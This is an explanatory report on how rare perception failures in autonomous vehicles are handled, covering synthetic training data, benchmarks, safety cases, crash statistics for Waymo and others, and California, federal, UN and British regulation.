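When a manufacturer learns that its detector misses an object, it can add examples to the training data, but very rare objects may have almost no examples to add. Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *M4World*, tested a way around this problem using trucks that carry large trees. From behind, the branches hide almost the whole truck, so it looks more like a hedge than a vehicle. The researchers, some of whom work at the Chinese delivery company Meituan, found fewer than five clips of such trucks in hundreds of thousands of hours of driving.

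The researchers started with a generative model that produces matching camera video and lidar data. A user specifies the road layout and the position and path of each object, and can describe an object's appearance in words or with a picture. The base model's training data included too few tree trucks for it to generate them reliably. The researchers trained it further on half tree-truck clips and half ordinary driving, so that it would learn to generate tree trucks without getting worse at other scenes. They left the original network unchanged and trained only a small set of added parameters.

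The adapted model then generated 500 ten-second clips of tree trucks in varied settings. Cheng and colleagues added these to 50,000 real clips, trained a detector on the combined set, and compared that detector with one trained on the real clips alone.

| Training data | Recall on tree trucks | mAP on ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 real clips | 1.0% | 66.7 |
| The same clips plus 500 synthetic ones | 69.7% | 66.8 |

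Adding synthetic clips, which made up only 1% of the new training set, raised the number of tree-truck boxes found from 1 to 69 out of 99, with no loss on ordinary objects. Chance cannot plausibly explain an increase this large.

The exact recall is much less certain. If the 99 boxes were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 60% to 78%. But each box marks one truck in one frame, so a single truck filmed at ten frames a second could produce all 99 in about ten seconds. With so few real clips available, the test set may contain only a handful of different trucks. If it contained four, each filmed for the same length of time, the result for one truck could change recall by up to 25 points.

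Cheng and colleagues do not state whether the trucks in the test set also appeared in the clips used to adapt the generator. If they did, the detector may have learned to find those trucks in particular. The researchers also give no false-alarm rate for tree trucks. A detector that has learned to recognize a truck in a mass of branches might also mistake a roadside hedge for a truck. The steady mAP is only partly reassuring, because a few extra false alarms would hardly change it.

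The experiment does not show how much better it is to train on the synthetic clips than to repeat the few real tree-truck clips many times. That comparison would have helped, because repeating clips would take far fewer resources than building a video generator.

The method also only helps with failures that somebody has already identified, such as a detector missing tree trucks, because engineers have to specify which objects to generate. Synthetic images may do less for trailers, whose low scores seem to be partly due to how little of their length a sensor can measure.

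### What vision-language models add

A vision-language model learns from images and text together, so it may recognize a sofa or a flagger even if neither appeared in its driving data. This could help especially with semantic corner cases. Waymo, for example, uses Gemini to find unusual scenes, which doesn't require running the model inside a moving car.

Vision-language models have had mixed results when choosing the car's path. On Waymo's long-tail test, the best entry, Poutine, was a vision-language model and scored 7.99. Two others, HMVLM and AutoVLA, scored 7.74 and 7.56. Two models of another kind, which generate paths by gradually removing noise, scored 7.72 and 7.78. A small network with no language ability scored 7.54, almost the same as AutoVLA. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also finds that language-based models vary more in performance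 on this test.

Poutine's lead may come from its training reward rather than its knowledge of language. Its developers used the raters' score as the reward, while AutoVLA's developers rewarded closeness to the recorded path. Optimising for the test's own measure is legitimate, but it can raise the score more than it improves driving. Xu and colleagues at Waymo hypothesise that step-by-step reasoning in words helps language models learn from varied datasets, but the entries differ in too many ways to test this.

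Language models can also lose visual detail. Waymo's simple baseline model for the test shrinks all eight camera views into one image of 768 by 768 pixels. Each view gets about 74,000 pixels, less than 1% of what an 8-megapixel camera records. A model that can interpret a traffic cone correctly may still be unable to find one in so few pixels. The baseline also uses only the current image, so it cannot distinguish a flashing light from a steady one.

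### From a score to a crash rate

None of these scores can be converted directly into crashes per mile. For each kind of hazard, the crash rate is roughly

encounters per mile × chance of failure per encounter × chance that the failure causes a crash

Benchmarks measure something related to the second term, but single-frame recall does not show whether the misses are scattered or all involve the same object. Benchmarks are little help in estimating the first term, because researchers deliberately include rare scenes more often than a car would meet them. The third term depends on speed, traffic and, in a Level 2 system, the driver.

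Suppose a car meets a pedestrian in its path every 10 miles and crashes in one encounter in a million. It would have one such crash every 10 million miles. If it also meets an overturned truck every million miles and crashes in one encounter in five, it would hit a truck every 5 million miles. Overturned trucks would be 100,000 times rarer than pedestrians but cause twice as many crashes. An mAP score would give the two classes equal weight or leave out overturned trucks.

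The rules of a benchmark can also exclude the most dangerous situations. nuScenes scores the detection of vehicles only within 50 m and pedestrians only within 40 m, but a car at 65 mph needs about 75 m to stop on a dry road. The benchmark ignores any object that returned no lidar or radar signal, so a detector's score doesn't drop when it misses a pedestrian those sensors failed to register.

Benchmarks are still useful for comparing versions of the same software or finding a weakness before it causes a crash. To link scores to crashes, researchers would need to test the same software both on a benchmark and over many miles of road. Ghosh and colleagues call that link an open problem for their work-zone scores.

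## How rare failures count in the safety case for deployment

Before a company removes the human driver, it has to judge from benchmark scores, track tests, road mileage and known failures whether the vehicle is safe enough. A safety case sets out the reasons for that judgement so that others can check them. Rare failures are the hardest part, because a company cannot test for a hazard nobody has thought of or drive far enough before launch to meet every hazard by chance.

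### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts with a claim about the vehicle that could turn out to be false. The evidence consists of test results, analyses and audits, and the argument explains why they support the claim. Aurora's *An Overview of the Safety Case Framework* (2021) calls an argument without evidence "baseless" and evidence without an argument trivial. A million driverless miles, for example, mean little until somebody explains which roads, software and kinds of crash they cover.

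The top claim in the framework that Aurora (2023) published is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Aurora divides this into five claims:

- Proficient: the vehicle is acceptably safe in normal operation.
- Fail-safe: it remains so when something breaks.
- Continuously improving: the company evaluates potential safety problems and corrects those that pose an unreasonable risk.
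- Resilient: the vehicle copes with foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events.
- Trustworthy: the company running it deserves trust.

Each of these divides again, and Aurora says the full framework has hundreds of claims and thousands of pieces of evidence. The framework specifies what each argument must achieve, and engineers decide how to achieve it. For each major product milestone, Aurora picks the relevant claims and assembles evidence for them. The framework alone therefore doesn't reveal how well Aurora has shown what it has to show.

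Waymo uses the terms differently. It approves each software release through what it calls its safety framework, and uses its safety case to examine whether that framework is sound. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the twelve criteria that Waymo applies to a release. Six of them relate most directly to perception and prediction failures in its cars.

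| Criterion | What Waymo assesses |
|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | Results in conflicts that other road users start, compared with a benchmark such as the attentive-driver model |
| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles, both observed and simulated, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Rates of improper stops, slowing and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | Violations per mile, or successes per encounter |
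| Vulnerable road users | Notable events involving pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists, drawn from all the criteria |
| High severity | Coverage of foreseeable scenarios that could badly injure someone, and how often new ones turn up |

Meeting one criterion can make another harder to meet. Waymo limits needless stops, and a rule against blocking other vehicles caused its cars to pass stopped school buses. The software release that triggered the fault presumably passed the company's review, so separate checks on stopping and on traffic rules were not enough to reveal the conflict.

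Favarò and colleagues, who work at Waymo, leave out the numerical targets. They argue that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure, and that nobody can yet combine all the sources of risk into one figure. Waymo (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to build the case for deployment. Outsiders can judge whether Waymo asks sensible questions about a release, but they can't see what score would stop the release.

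### A worked example: crossing trailers

A hypothetical Level 4 car drives at up to 65 mph on highways with side roads, and its developer claims that it detects crossing trailers in time to avoid hitting them. The claim must specify a detection distance. With a half-second delay before braking, the car needs about 75 m to stop from 65 mph on a dry road and about 120 m on a wet one. The developer can then divide the claim into parts that tests could refute.

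| Narrower claim | Evidence | Observation that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The sensors register the trailer from at least 120 m | Track tests with flatbeds, tankers and blank-sided trailers, by day and night | A type of trailer that returns too little data at that range |
| The software confirms an obstacle within the half-second delay | Recorded crossings replayed through the new software | The software drops the trailer's track while it is still crossing |
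| The software predicts the crossing from the truck's first movement | Recordings of trucks leaving side roads | The software predicts that a truck rolling past a stop sign will wait |
| One sensor's failure does not prevent braking | Tests with each sensor blocked in turn | The car brakes only when two sensors agree |
| The car slows down when it cannot see far enough | Tests in fog, glare and rain | A drive at 65 mph on a wet road with a detection range of 80 m |

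Tesla's account of the Delray Beach crash would contradict two of these claims. The camera did not track the truck consistently, and automatic emergency braking required matching detections from the camera and radar. Tesla made no such claims for that car, a Level 2 vehicle, but writing them down would have exposed both weaknesses before the crash.

The developer also has to decide how much testing is enough. Suppose the car meets a crossing trailer every 1,000 miles, and the developer will accept one collision with a trailer per 100 million miles. The car may then fail in no more than one crossing in 100,000. If its true chance of failure is p, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is

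(1 − p)ⁿ

If a system has probability p of failing each independent test, its chance of passing n tests without a failure falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n tests without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 tests without a failure.

An argument that two detection systems fail independently can replace most of the tests. Suppose either system can apply the brakes, and each passes 1,000 tests. The upper limit on each system's failure rate is then 3 in 1,000. If they fail independently, both will miss the same trailer less than 0.003 × 0.003 of the time, or 9 times in a million, which is just within the target of 1 in 100,000. The 2,000 tests can replace 300,000 only if the assumption of independence holds.

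A rare hazard can invalidate the safety case by making that assumption false. If one trailer in 10,000 has a feature that hides it from both systems, the car will fail ten times as often as the developer allows. A set of 1,000 tests with randomly chosen trailers would have only about a 10% chance of including such a trailer. The developer therefore has to look for shared causes deliberately, for example by testing overturned trucks or using different training data for each system. Because either system can brake alone, the safety case also needs a claim that the car will not brake unnecessarily too often.

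### What the standards require for unknown hazards

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) compares the main standards. The oldest, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions, such as a failed component or a software defect. It defines safety as the "absence of unreasonable risk", a phrase later standards and Waymo have adopted. Under ISO 26262, developers usually assess each hazard separately and call the vehicle safe once no single hazard carries unreasonable risk.

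ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. It attributes them to incomplete requirements or to the limits of the technology, and calls the circumstance that exposes such a weakness a triggering condition. Uber's software had an incomplete requirement because it did not assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing. A camera that cannot make out a pedestrian against low sun has a technical limit, and the low sun is the triggering condition.

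Under the standard, developers should shrink the set of unknown hazardous scenarios by repeatedly testing, analysing what went wrong and revising the design, until the remaining risk is no longer unreasonable. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), a proposal for structuring safety arguments, applies the same idea to the acceptance criteria. A developer needs enough confidence that unknown scenarios will not raise the risk above its limits, and has to keep checking this after deployment.

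Nobody can count unknown scenarios directly, but the pattern of discoveries gives a clue. A standard statistical estimate, known as Good–Turing, puts the chance that the next event will be of a new type at roughly

number of types seen exactly once / total number of events

If analysts sort 500 near-collisions into types and 20 types appear only once, about 4% of future near-collisions will be of a type they haven't seen. Waymo's high-severity criterion uses a related measure, the rate at which new scenarios turn up.

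The estimate depends on how finely analysts sort the events. It also leaves out objects that the software never detected, unless people or a more powerful detector review a random sample of the raw sensor data.

Koopman and Widen object that ISO 21448 still assumes developers can write sufficiently complete specifications before deployment. They also consider a safety claim inadequate if it covers only the operational design domain and the vehicle has no safe response to leaving that domain, for example when a car meant for dry streets reaches a flooded one.

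UL 4600, a US standard written for automated vehicles, makes the safety case the central requirement. Its long lists of prompts about unusual conditions are meant to keep developers from overlooking them. It also addresses the risk of the vehicle as a whole and highly recommends adding up the risks from separate hazards. The sum matters because a thousand hazards can each look negligible and still be dangerous together. But the standard lets the developer define "safe" in its own safety case, so two vehicles could both conform while meeting very different levels of safety.

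### How many miles prove a low death rate

The rule for clean tests also works for miles. If fatal crashes occur at random at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is

e^(−λn)

If λ is the number of deaths per mile, the probability of driving n miles without a death is e^(−λn). Setting this probability to 5% gives λ ≈ 3/n. US traffic deaths occur at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that an automated fleet's death rate is no higher, a company would have to drive 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock published this calculation in 2016 for the RAND Corporation, a research institute.

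The company would need to drive about 435 million miles to pass the test with one death, and about 580 million with two. Waymo says its fleet had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, but this doesn't mean it was about to pass. Automated-vehicle companies had by then reported two deaths to NHTSA since 2021, according to the California State Assembly, which does not name the companies or assign fault. Waymo says it has too few miles for a meaningful comparison of deaths and does not publish one.

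The national death rate is open to dispute as a benchmark because it includes freeways and rural roads, where Waymo has driven little or not at all. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted 4,895 human drivers involved in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles on non-freeway roads in Waymo's areas. That is 2.2 per 100 million miles, about twice the national figure, partly because a crash between two cars adds two drivers to the count. Against this benchmark, 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough.

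All these distances assume that the software stays the same. Waymo's fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, according to Waymo (2026), so 275 million miles would take it up to 69 weeks. The company changes its software much more often than once in that time. Miles driven with earlier releases are still useful because most of the software carries over, but they can't reveal faults introduced by a new release. Smaller companies are much further from such proof. Aurora's 250,000 driverless miles are less than a thousandth of the 275 million.

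### Waymo's injury record

Injuries happen often enough to compare Waymo's record with that of human drivers. The table uses Waymo's data to June 2026. The second column gives Waymo's estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas, regardless of fault. The figures in the first two rows are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo published.

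| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | About 1,020 | About 180 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury in a rear-end crash | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Injury at an intersection, between vehicles | 404 | 15 | 96% |

The pedestrian result is unlikely to be luck. If the expected number is right, seven crashes are consistent with a true reduction of roughly 84% to 97%. Waymo raised the human injury figures to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported to police. Without that adjustment, the expected number of pedestrian injury crashes for human drivers would be about 63, and the reduction would still be 89%.

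Companies must report minor scrapes that human drivers rarely report to the police. In an independent check, Teoh and colleagues, who include researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), read each crash report and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known brand. Only 22% of the 736 incidents in their final sample, which covered several companies, possibly met that standard.

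Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024. Their rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the human drivers' rate of 4.06. Their injury crash rate was 81% lower. The overall rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, but Waymo had driven little there.

The independent evidence on pedestrians is much weaker because it rests on a single Waymo crash. The result is consistent with anything from 97% fewer pedestrian crashes to 69% more. Three crashes involved cyclists, slightly more than expected from the human rate, again with a very wide range. These results don't contradict Waymo's later figures, which cover more than five times the distance and count only injuries. But the 93% reduction for pedestrians still depends on Waymo's own analysis, although the company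 has published the data behind it.

The IIHS study is a preprint submitted to a journal. It relies on the researchers' judgement of incomplete crash reports and on mileage that Waymo supplied. It also compares Waymo's cars with human drivers in general, including drunk and distracted ones. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, which left fewer people to injure. The empty cars cannot explain the whole difference, because Waymo's cars were also in 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed.

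Carol Flannagan, a crash researcher at the University of Michigan, said in a comment published by Waymo that the consistency across cities strengthens the conclusions. Critics cited by Quartz (2026), all analysts, point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The results therefore may not hold in other kinds of places, and they exclude freeways.

Waymo judges whether its cars are safe enough in a review before each release. It uses these crash figures afterwards to check whether the review was right, and does not present them as proof of sufficient safety. This is sensible because the safety case has to support the release Waymo is about to deploy, and crash data cover only software it has already run.

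### Ten common hazards or a thousand rare ones

Two fleets can have the same crash rate today and very different prospects. Suppose one fleet faces ten types of hazard, each causing a crash once per million miles, and the other faces a thousand types, each causing a crash once per 100 million miles. Both fleets crash at the same total rate:

10 × 10⁻⁶ = 1,000 × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻⁵ per mile

That is one crash per 100,000 miles. Now suppose the developer fixes each type of hazard perfectly after its first crash. A type with rate r remains undiscovered after T miles with probability e^(−rT), so the expected crash rate is

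N × r × e^(−rT)

where N is the number of types. After a million miles, rT is 1 for the fleet with ten hazards. Its expected crash rate has fallen by 63%, because e⁻¹ is 0.37. For the fleet with a thousand hazards, rT is only 0.01, and the rate has fallen by 1%. Its developer has fixed about ten faults, more than the other developer, with almost nothing to show for it.

The table gives the share of the original crash rate that remains at longer distances. The last row adds a fleet with even rarer hazards and the same initial rate. The last column is for the distance Waymo had driven by June 2026.

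| Hazards | After 1 million miles | After 100 million | After 271 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 types at 10⁻⁶ per mile | 37% | Almost none | Almost none |
| 1,000 types at 10⁻⁸ per mile | 99% | 37% | 7% |
| 100,000 types at 10⁻¹⁰ per mile | 99.99% | 99% | 97% |

Koopman has argued that surprises may have a "heavy tail", with most of the risk spread across many very rare events. A developer could then keep fixing the problems its cars encounter and see little improvement, because the next crash would nearly always have a new cause.

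The calculation also shows why fleet size matters. Waymo's cars drive a million miles in less than two days, so the company can quickly find hazards that a small competitor might not meet for years. But while the company learns, it also exposes the public to the hazards it hasn't found yet.

Real fixes are less effective than the ones in the example. If each fix removed only half of a hazard's risk, the rate for the fleet with ten hazards would fall by 32% instead of 63%. Waymo's recall remedies for school buses and freeway work zones did not stop the incidents. New software can also add hazards. But developers can find hazards before a crash by studying near-collisions, simulations and other companies' accidents, and one change may fix many types of hazard. For example, a general ability to detect solid objects would help with sofas, tree trucks and overturned trailers.

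Counting repeated events can help a developer or regulator tell which kind of fleet it is dealing with. Over the first million miles, both fleets would meet about ten hazardous events if nobody fixed anything. In the fleet with ten hazards, several events would be repeats, and only about four types would appear exactly once. In the fleet with a thousand hazards, nearly every event would be a different type. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next event will be a new type is therefore about 37% in the first fleet and 99% in the second. These percentages match the shares of risk that would remain after perfect fixes. Ten events are too few for a reliable estimate, but a large fleet would soon collect enough.

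Companies that describe a crash as exceptionally rare usually mean to reassure, but the rarity is reassuring only if the system has few other exceptionally rare faults. If it has many, fixing the one that caused the crash leaves the total risk almost unchanged.

### Lower average harm or no unreasonable risk anywhere

One position is that society should allow automated vehicles as soon as they cause less harm on average than human drivers, a test known as positive risk balance. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, the association of US state highway safety offices, objects in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect automated vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Waymo cites a RAND study that found that deploying slightly better vehicles early could prevent more harm than waiting for much better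 ones.

This is a strong argument, because people are also hurt when deployment is delayed. If Waymo's estimate is right, its cars have already avoided about 55 crashes with serious injuries or deaths. A rule that required statistical proof of a low death rate before launch would also be impossible to satisfy, because the proof would take hundreds of millions of driverless miles, which a company can only drive by deploying.

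The opposing position accepts the test but also requires that no group of people and no kind of situation carry an unreasonable risk, because an average can hide harm shifted from one group to another. Suppose human drivers seriously injure 20 people in 100 million miles, one of them a road worker, and robotaxis seriously injure four over the same distance, three of them road workers. Total serious injuries would fall by 80%, but those to road workers would triple. The workers would gain little from the lower average, and they never agreed to the extra risk.

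Koopman and Widen add that a good average does not excuse negligence or dangerous breaches of traffic law. They also note that 11 of 74 robotaxi incidents reported by San Francisco's fire department happened near the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. This is a reason to examine how harm is distributed, but it doesn't establish that the cars were more dangerous there, because the district has unusually many emergency calls and the count is not adjusted for how far the cars drove in it.

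Both positions accept some risk. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) calls the demand for zero risk an absolute notion of safety and distinguishes it from relative notions, which set a level of acceptable risk. The two positions disagree on whether to set only one level for the whole fleet or to add a separate level for each situation. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* proposes using both kinds of criteria, and Favarò and colleagues call the choice between average results and behaviour in particular events a false one.

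The stricter position is hard to apply because regulators have to decide what counts as a situation. If they define situations too broadly, they are judging an average again, and if they define them too narrowly, every crash becomes a situation in which the vehicle always fails. Narrower definitions also leave less data for each situation. Human drivers would have injured pedestrians in 93 crashes over Waymo's distance. If 1% of those crashes involved a particular group, such as road workers, the expected number for that group would be 0.93. Even if Waymo's cars had injured nobody in the group, their true risk of doing so could still be about three times the human level.

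Crash statistics can support a claim about pedestrians in general but not about every vulnerable group. For small groups, the safety case has to rely on tests and on evidence of how the cars behave, such as how often they enter a work zone. A company can meet both demands more easily if a regulator restricts only the situation in which its cars are failing, as California did when it banned Waymo from freeways.

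### California's rules since April 2026

Rules that California adopted on 28 April 2026 require companies to prepare a structured safety case covering hardware, software and operations, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company must also test with a safety driver, then without one, before it applies to deploy commercially. Some provisions took effect at once, and the department is phasing in others.

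Each testing phase must cover at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 miles for heavy trucks, which California previously barred. Only 100,000 of the truck miles in each phase have to be driven in the state. These distances can reveal basic incompetence but provide very little evidence about rare hazards. A car that completed 50,000 miles without a crash could still crash once every 17,000 miles on average. The human drivers in the IIHS study had one police-reported crash about every 246,000 miles, so it would take roughly 740,000 crash-free miles to show that a car was at least as good. The safety case therefore has to supply most of the evidence on severe but uncommon failures.

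The rules also drop the requirement to count disengagements, which occur when a test driver takes over or the automation switches off. Companies instead report system failures, total mileage and cases in which a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve or drive it. Companies testing vehicles must also report hard braking on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more, defined as losing at least 3 m/s (7 mph) while slowing at more than 5 m/s² for half a second or longer. Each hard-braking report must state what type of object the software perceived.

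Hard-braking reports could give regulators their first systematic view of false alarms. They won't reveal missed objects, because a car that fails to detect a truck does not brake for it. They also leave out vehicles already in commercial service and slower streets, including the one where a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica.

Police can now issue a notice to the company when one of its cars breaks a traffic law. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer considered the driving a clear danger. Emergency officials can also order a company to clear an area, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. Such an order can clear cars from a closed road even if they fail to recognise the closure, provided officials know about it in time.

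The DMV's new power to impose targeted restrictions also lets it limit a fleet's speed and the weather in which it operates. To have a restriction lifted, a company submits data showing how it has corrected the problem. A few weeks without a recurrence would be weak evidence that a rare fault had been fixed, so the department would also need to know the cause and see tests of the fix.

### Federal, UN and British measures

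US federal regulation works mostly after the fact. NHTSA enforces its vehicle standards and looks for patterns of incidents that point to a defect. Koopman and Widen note that the agency has not historically weighed a defect against a vehicle's overall safety benefit. This is why Waymo can report far fewer injuries than human drivers and still have to recall its software over school buses.

Since 2021 NHTSA has also required companies to report crashes involving automation. In June 2025 it raised the damage threshold closer to the one for police reports, which should remove many trivial incidents from the data. When Teoh and colleagues published their study in July 2026, federal rules still did not require companies to report mileage, so outsiders could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, which reports its mileage voluntarily. The researchers want companies to report monthly mileage for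 each location and record more clearly whether software or a person was driving. California will require crash reports in the federal format even if the federal government drops its own requirement. Crash reporting depends on companies giving complete accounts, which Cruise failed to do after its car dragged a pedestrian.

UN Regulation No. 157 has covered automated lane-keeping since 2021. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft of a broader regulation on automated driving systems, which combines a safety case with an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety. UN vehicle regulations apply only in countries that adopt them.

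Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024 but left much of the detail to later regulations, and it plans full implementation in the second half of 2027. The act calls for safety principles under which automated vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That standard is closer to the attentive driver in Waymo's collision tests than to the average driver in its injury statistics.
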